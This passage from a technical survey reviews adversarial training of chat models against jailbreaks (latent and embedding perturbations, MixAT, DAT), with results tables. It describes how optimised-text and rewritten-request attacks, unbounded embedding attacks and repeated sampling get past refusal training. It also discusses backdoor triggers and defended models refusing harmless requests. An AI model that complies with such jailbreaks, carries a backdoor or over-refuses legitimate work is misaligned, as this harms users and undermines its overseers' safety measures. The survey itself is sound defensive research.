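The combined version applies PGD to every text and also makes one type of change to it, chosen at random: a simple edit, a gradient-guided swap or an insertion. It leaves out paraphrases because they had helped so little.

Combined training protects against both swap and insertion attacks. In eight of the nine swap comparisons, attacks need the most edits to succeed against models trained this way, though the margin is sometimes only one to three edits. The exception is the reranker under gradient-guided swaps, where training on those swaps alone does better. Combined training also keeps nearly all the protection of insertion training.

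Specialised training can still give more protection than combined training when it is stronger. The reward model trained hardest on gradient-guided swaps withstood 403 simple edits and 382 gradient-guided ones, compared with 276 and 272 for the combined version, with almost the same accuracy (62.8% versus 62.9%). But inserted sentences raised its score 1.04% of the time, versus 0.03% for the combined version. Tamber and colleagues don't report how well a combined model trained at high strength resists these attacks.

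Combined training took about 20 GPU-hours for the retriever, 160 for the reranker and 36 for the reward model. It used the most compute of the adversarial training runs because both PGD and gradient-guided swaps need extra gradients. Without times for ordinary training, it is unclear how much compute this added. The reward model lost 0.4 points of effectiveness with combined training, while both search models gained.

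The apparent protection from training also depends on the attacker's budget. The main tests allow 512 steps with 256 candidates each, or about 131,000 scored texts per attack, far more than TextFooler usually needs. With a sixteenth of that budget, simple edits succeeded on 72% of texts against the ordinary retriever and 9% against one trained hard against them. With the full budget, they succeeded on 99.7% and 78%.

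RLHF trains the chat model to produce replies that score well, whether or not they are good, so it acts as a persistent attack on the reward model. Tamber and colleagues therefore trained chat models with ordinary and combined reward models. A language model judge preferred replies from the chat models trained with combined reward models in about 46% of comparisons, and replies from the others in 39–43%. The chat models trained with combined reward models also drifted less from their starting point. The high-strength combined reward model was hardly more accurate than the ordinary one (67.1% against 66.9%), so the small improvement probably doesn't come from accuracy alone.

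### From scores to inference labels

The split between swaps and insertions fits the AdvGLUE results, where SMART and FreeLB did not make RoBERTa better at handling distracting additions. Even without adversarial training, a classifier can resist one attack and fail under another. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, a 2026 study of spam filters, tested a RoBERTa classifier that scored 99.7% on unaltered messages and 94.1% after the attacker deleted characters, but only 17.6% after the attacker added invisible characters.

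Adversarial training may transfer better between attacks as models get larger. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained classifiers with up to 12 billion parameters against adversarial text added to the end of the input. The defence often transferred better to a different kind of attack in larger models. Size alone was not a reliable defence. In spam classification, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

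The training rule for insertions doesn't carry over directly to MNLI, because inserting a sentence can change the correct label. If the premise says that the museum closed its east wing, adding an unrelated fact to the premise leaves the hypothesis "Part of the museum was shut" entailed. Adding the same fact to the hypothesis makes the correct label neutral, since the premise doesn't support it. A trainer would have to insert sentences only into the premise and exclude any that are relevant to the hypothesis.

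## Targeted latent adversarial training of chat models

The error that developers most want to prevent in a chat model is a harmful reply, such as instructions for making a weapon, rather than a classifier's wrong label. They fine-tune chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. Since 2024, several groups have adapted the methods of FreeLB, SMART and TAVAT to this problem. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) cites all three as forerunners.

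A chat model should refuse a harmful request however it is worded, whereas word substitutions can change the correct label of an inference pair. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, therefore treat prompts as triggers for bad replies, not as texts whose meaning an attack must preserve. However, a model can do perfectly on harmful requests by refusing everything, so the training also needs harmless requests.

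### Perturbing activations towards a harmful reply

A chat model's layers compute vectors called *latent activations* from the embeddings. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) perturbed these activations without targeting a particular failure, to protect against failures that developers had not identified. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced the targeted form of latent adversarial training (LAT).

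Their jailbreak data consist of triples: a harmful request $x$, a harmful reply $r$ and a refusal $c$. For each batch, the program does the following:

1. It runs the requests through the model and adds a perturbation to the activations at several layers, usually four. It perturbs only the tokens of the request, not those of the reply.
2. It adjusts the perturbations by PGD to make $r$ more probable and $c$ less probable. Each layer has its own perturbation bound.
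3. It keeps the perturbations in place and updates the model to make $c$ more probable and $r$ less probable.
4. It also trains the model on ordinary requests without any perturbation, to preserve its general ability.

Let $f$ be the part of the model before the perturbation and $g$ the part after it. The attack minimises

$$L_{\text{attack}}=-\log P\big(r\mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big)-\log\Big(1-P\big(c\mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big)\Big),\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon,$$

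and the model then minimises

$$L_{\text{model}}=-\log P\big(c\mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big)-\log\Big(1-P\big(r\mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big)\Big)+L_{\text{benign}}.$$

The last term is either the ordinary loss on good replies to harmless requests or the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on them. Sheshadri and colleagues generally got better results with the KL divergence.

In an invented example that treats each reply as a single choice, the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.90 and the harmful reply 0.05. The perturbation changes these to 0.30 and 0.60, which lowers the attack loss from 5.30 to 0.87. The first two terms of the model's loss rise from 0.16 to 2.12, and the update reduces them with the perturbation still in place. The attack loss and the model's loss oppose each other but aren't exact negatives of each other, so LAT, like TAT, only approximates the min-max scheme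 of Mądry and colleagues.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses LAT as a baseline. The baseline perturbs the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, limits the perturbation's length to 6.0, and uses sixteen search steps and four model updates for each round of attack.

### Who chooses the target

Both TAT and targeted LAT steer the model towards a specified wrong answer, but they choose that answer differently. In TAT, the model's own errors determine how often each wrong label is targeted, and this can change during training. In targeted LAT, the designer decides in advance which behaviour to prevent and supplies an example of it for every request. The method doesn't use the model's error rates, and it can't target a failure that nobody has thought of.

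The perturbation can also target behaviours other than harmful compliance. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) trains on 66 statements about personality traits, whereas earlier LAT work used 500 to 4,500 harmful examples and at least 150,000 harmless ones. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the perturbation pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement. If the model can only agree or disagree, there is just one wrong answer, as on most GLUE tasks.

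With open-ended replies, naming the target makes much more difference. Suppose a model is about to begin its reply to a harmful request. It gives a probability of 0.90 to a word that begins a refusal, 0.02 to the first word of the specified harmful reply, and 0.08 to all other words together. The gradient rule used earlier for three labels gives these steps in the scores:

| Step | Refusal | Specified harmful reply | All other words |
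|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the refusal | −0.10 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Towards the harmful reply | −0.90 | +0.98 | −0.08 |

Four fifths of the increase from the untargeted step goes to words that may lead to another harmful reply, a harmless reply, or nonsense. Training against nonsense is unlikely to improve safety much.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted LAT on Llama 3 8B. Untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT under some attacks and much worse under others. This is more direct evidence for targeting than anything in the TAT paper. It shows that having a target helped, but not whether it matters which harmful reply is used as the target.

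### Continuous attacks on the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues perturb the input embeddings instead. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), searches for the perturbation that makes the harmful reply most probable, then solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(c\mid x+\delta)+\log p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y'\mid x')\big],$$

where $x'$ and $y'$ are an ordinary request and a good reply to it.

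CAT and LAT use different terms to discourage the harmful reply. If that reply has probability $p$, the slope of the term with respect to the reply's log-odds is $p$ in LAT and $1-p$ in CAT. At $p=0.01$, the slopes are 0.01 and 0.99, so CAT would keep suppressing replies that are already very unlikely. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this could make models stop answering harmless requests, so they added a cut-off. They also tried LAT's version of the term but couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful.

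A variant called CAPO does not require ordinary requests. It trains the model until the odds of the refusal over the harmful reply, measured under the perturbation, exceed the original model's unperturbed odds by a fixed factor. The usual setting makes this factor $e^2$, or about 7.4. Because the objective targets a specific factor, it does not reward making refusals ever more likely.

### Results from 2024

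For chat models, the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful reply. The main baseline in both 2024 papers was R2D2, which trains on real text that a program optimises to attack the model. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, roughly measures general ability. Some of Xhonneux and colleagues' results follow, in percent.

| Model and training | Optimised text (GCG) | Rewritten requests (PAIR) | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
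|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25 | 40 | 97.5 | 69.4 |
| with CAT | 5 | 40 | 65 | 67.3 |
| with CAPO | 0 | 0 | 90 | 67.2 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5 | 90 | 100 | 54.3 |
| with CAT | 17.5 | 77.5 | 100 | 50.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 75 | 87.5 | 100 | 60.3 |
| with CAT | 5 | 10 | 99 | 56.7 |
| R2D2 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 | 61.7 |

CAT gives all three models strong protection against optimised text, but only Zephyr gets strong protection against rewritten requests. The table labels the trained Zephyr model CAPO, but the paper's text and settings suggest the model was trained with CAT. Each attack used 40 requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

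The perturbations clearly contributed, since preference training without them changed the success rate of optimised-text attacks by only 2.5 points on two models. One search step seemed to be enough, as it was for TAT. On the small model Gemma, one-step CAPO lowered the success rate from 70% to 7.5%, while the ten-step version lowered it to 17.5%.

Xhonneux and colleagues also argue that resistance to embedding attacks predicts resistance to text attacks, citing a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075). In a standard test, those figures imply only four data points, all of them versions of Gemma. Their results for PAIR on Phi-3-mini and Mistral show that the prediction can fail for another class of attack.

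Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with embedding perturbations. The table gives their results for Llama 3, in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Average of six attacks | Most successful attack | Rewritten requests (PAIR) | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.6 | 48.8 | 8.9 | 100 | 63.8 |
| Refusal training | 6.0 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 100 | 63.9 |
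| With embedding perturbations and LAT | 1.8 | 6.8 | 3.3 | 99.8 | 61.3 |

Refusal training alone accounts for about three quarters of the drop in the average. Perturbations account for the rest, and they also reverse the increase under rewritten requests. The table doesn't show how much of their effect comes from perturbing hidden layers and how much from perturbing embeddings. The paper tested embedding perturbations separately on Llama 2, and adding LAT gave the best robustness on average there.

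The success rates depend heavily on which grader is used. For the original Llama 2 model under one class of attack, one automatic grader counted 20.8% of attempts as successful and another counted 94.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues used the stricter grader for their main results and estimated from reading the replies that, in some cases, most of the successes it counted were still false positives.

They also used LAT to remove *backdoors*, which make a model behave harmfully when a prompt contains a secret trigger. For one of the five models, a reward model gave replies to prompts with the trigger an average score of −12.9. Ordinary preference training raised this to −8.7, and LAT raised it to 2.7, although the training data did not include the trigger. LAT was less effective at removing hazardous knowledge. When the researchers repeatedly retrained the models on two examples, those trained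 with LAT recovered 59.9% of the lost performance, compared with 74.7% for those trained without it.

### What the training costs

CAT and LAT each need about 700 times fewer forward and backward passes than R2D2. (The figure of 299 in the paper by Xhonneux and colleagues is for CAPO.) The reduction in GPU time is much smaller: Sheshadri and colleagues measured about 36 times fewer GPU-hours for LAT than for R2D2. *MixAT* (2025) gives estimates for Zephyr-7B of 128 GPU-hours for R2D2 and about 13 for CAT.

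LAT needs about nine times as many passes as ordinary refusal training. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tries to reduce the computation further by computing attacks on a smaller copy of the model that keeps only the most important neurons.

### Adding real text attacks

*MixAT* introduced a method of the same name that combines text attacks with embedding perturbations. The program takes a rewritten version $x'$ of a harmful request and searches for a perturbation around it:

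$$\hat x=x'+\delta,\qquad x'\in R(x),\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon,$$

where $R(x)$ is the set of rewritten versions. By default, it does this for half of the batches and perturbs the plain requests in the other half. A small perturbation around the original request can't reach a rewritten one, just as FreeLB's bound can exclude the embeddings of a substitute word. MixAT moves the centre of the ball instead of enlarging it.

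The paper also tested earlier defences on 40 harmful requests, using a stricter measure. An attacker may try every method in the test, and the defence fails on a request if any of them succeeds. XSTest consists of 250 harmless requests for detecting *over-refusal*, a model's tendency to refuse what it should answer. These are the results for Llama 3, in percent:

| Training | Rewritten requests (PAIR) | Optimised text (GCG) | Human-written jailbreaks | Any attack | XSTest requests answered |
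|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.5 | 47.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| CAT | 70.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| LAT, released model | 20.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 40.0 | 63.6 |
| LAT, retrained | 37.5 | 17.5 | 52.5 | 67.5 | 84.4 |
| Rewritten text only | 22.5 | 52.5 | 40.0 | 70.0 | 84.4 |
| MixAT | 2.5 | 22.5 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| MixAT with some optimised text | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 47.6 |

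CAT protects against optimised text but not against PAIR's rewritten requests, and training on rewritten text does roughly the reverse. Tamber and colleagues found a similar split in search models between swapped words and inserted content. MixAT gives better overall protection against optimised and rewritten text, though it is weaker than CAT against optimised text. Adding some optimised text to MixAT's training closes that gap but makes training take about eight times as long on the same hardware.

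MixAT's training attacks also have to be updated as the model changes. When the researchers generated all of them on the original Llama 3, the rate at which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25% to 52.5%. This may also be why TextFooler examples made for an earlier version of BERT gave little protection.

The released LAT model did much better than CAT, but *MixAT* reports failing to reproduce it with the published code. Both of its LAT versions of Zephyr did poorly: one still failed on 97.5% of requests, and the other failed on 52.5% but scored 22.9% on MMLU, slightly below random guessing. Sheshadri and colleagues had warned that LAT is hard to tune.

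The evaluations also differ on which defence is better. Under PAIR, Xhonneux and colleagues reported attack success rates of 10% for CAT on Zephyr and 60% for R2D2, although their text gives the second figure as 40%. *MixAT* reports 42.5% for the released CAT model and 7.5% for the released R2D2 model. Differences in the attacker's settings or the judge might explain the reversal, but a ranking based on one evaluation with 40 requests is unreliable.

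### The cost in refused requests

In the first studies, over-refusal looked like a minor problem for continuous methods. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 simple requests, such as "Tell me a story", in the style of their harmful training data. CAT-trained Zephyr answered nearly all of them, while R2D2 answered 42.5%. They concluded that R2D2 had overfitted to the grammar of harmful requests.

The released CAT version of Zephyr answered 97.5% of the simple requests in *MixAT*'s tests but only 50.8% of XSTest, compared with 33.6% for R2D2. The released LAT version of Llama 3 answered 63.6% of XSTest, although Sheshadri and colleagues had measured 99.8% on harmless requests written by GPT-4. Training can teach a model to answer obviously safe requests while it still refuses safe ones that resemble harmful requests.

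The next table shows the trade-off on four models. The first figure in each cell is the rate at which at least one attack succeeded, and the second is the share of XSTest requests answered. All the defended models come from *MixAT*'s own training runs.

| Model | Original | CAT | LAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100 / 98.8 | 67.5 / 50.0 | 97.5 / 93.2 | 15.0 / 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.0 / 98.0 | 82.5 / 48.4 | 67.5 / 84.4 | 25.0 / 40.0 |
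| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 / 99.2 | 92.5 / 52.4 | 75.0 / 78.8 | 15.0 / 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100 / 98.8 | 82.5 / 42.0 | – | 7.5 / 47.2 |

MixAT resists attacks far better than the other methods, but on three of the four models it refuses more than half of these harmless requests. The paper calls MixAT's trade-off between robustness and utility superior, which is hard to accept for anyone who wants to use the model. The problem wouldn't show up in MMLU scores, which fall by at most about two points on any of the four models. Still, refusing more often can't account for all of MixAT's robustness, because on the larger models CAT refuses harmless requests about as often and fails on most harmful ones.

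A developer can weaken the defence after training by scaling down the *adapter*, the small set of added parameters in which the methods store what the model has learned. *MixAT* tested this by multiplying these parameters by a constant. On Zephyr, values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of utility.

### Unseen attacks and fixed targets

Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the limited range of training requests. Perturbation searches find the worst point near each request, but a small dataset leaves out many ordinary ways of asking, so trained models can still fail when someone rewords or translates a request. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), starts from harmful replies, uses another language model to generate varied requests that might lead to them, and then applies CAT to those requests. For each kind of harmful behaviour,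 DAT generates 1,000 requests and keeps the 16 that work best against the model.

Hu and colleagues report considerably better robustness than earlier methods. They also prove that if the generated requests closely match real ones, the loss on them is close to the true loss. The proof gives limited support for their actual training, because they kept only the most effective 1.6% of requests, which changes the distribution the proof is about. They remove the perturbation bound, as Li and colleagues do with FreeLB++.

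Another approach does not use harmful replies. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, argue that many attacks work by removing the same "refusal feature" from a model's activations. They remove this feature directly during training and report better robustness with considerably less computation than earlier adversarial training. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) removes the feature with a mask and adds a calibration step after training.

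This approach may carry its own risk of over-refusal. One version shifts the activations of a harmful request towards those of harmless requests, then trains the model to refuse. If the shift is large enough, the model could learn to refuse harmless requests too.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that using a fixed harmful reply or a single refusal feature exposes the model to only one kind of bad behaviour at a time, while real jailbreaks produce many. Their method learns several perturbations at an early layer and measures the average change $c_k$ that each causes at a deeper one. It then maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix $C=[c_1,\dots,c_K]$.

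This rewards large changes that point in different directions. Two changes of length 1 in the same direction give a norm of 1.41, while two perpendicular ones give 2. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all the perturbations. Unlike LAT's benign loss, this method also trains the model to keep its original answers to harmless requests under the same perturbations, which should discourage over-refusal.

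Chen and colleagues report more varied harmful replies during training and better resistance to jailbreaks, without excessive refusals. However, their search no longer targets harmful replies, so it could produce large changes unrelated to safety, which may be why untargeted LAT did worse in 2024. They counter this by optimising only on harmful requests and looking for changes that are consistent across those requests. All three models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

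### Attackers that adapt

Xhonneux and colleagues report the strongest results against an attack described as adaptive. The attack succeeded on every request against the original Phi-3-mini and on none after training with CAT or CAPO. Other researchers had designed the attack before these defences existed, so it adapted to the model's responses but not to the training method.

When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the bound on the embedding attack, it defeated every model they tested, whether or not the model had been adversarially trained. Ordinary users can't alter embeddings, but anyone who has a model's weights can. Ordinary users can still improve their chances of getting a harmful reply by repeating a request. When the *MixAT* researchers sampled ten replies per request from their Llama 3 model, increasing the randomness of the sampling barely changed the average attack success rate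 but made it more likely that at least one of the ten replies was harmful.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) uses a more demanding test for a related defence. The researchers train a new attacker from scratch against each defended model, using 15 harmful behaviours, and then test it on 85 others. The tests of LAT, CAT and MixAT described above did not include an attacker trained this way. The paper also tests fixed jailbreak templates, which succeeded on 62.6% of attempts against the undefended Qwen3-8B and on none after activation consistency training. For Gemma-4-E4B, the rate fell from 73.5% to 11.2%.
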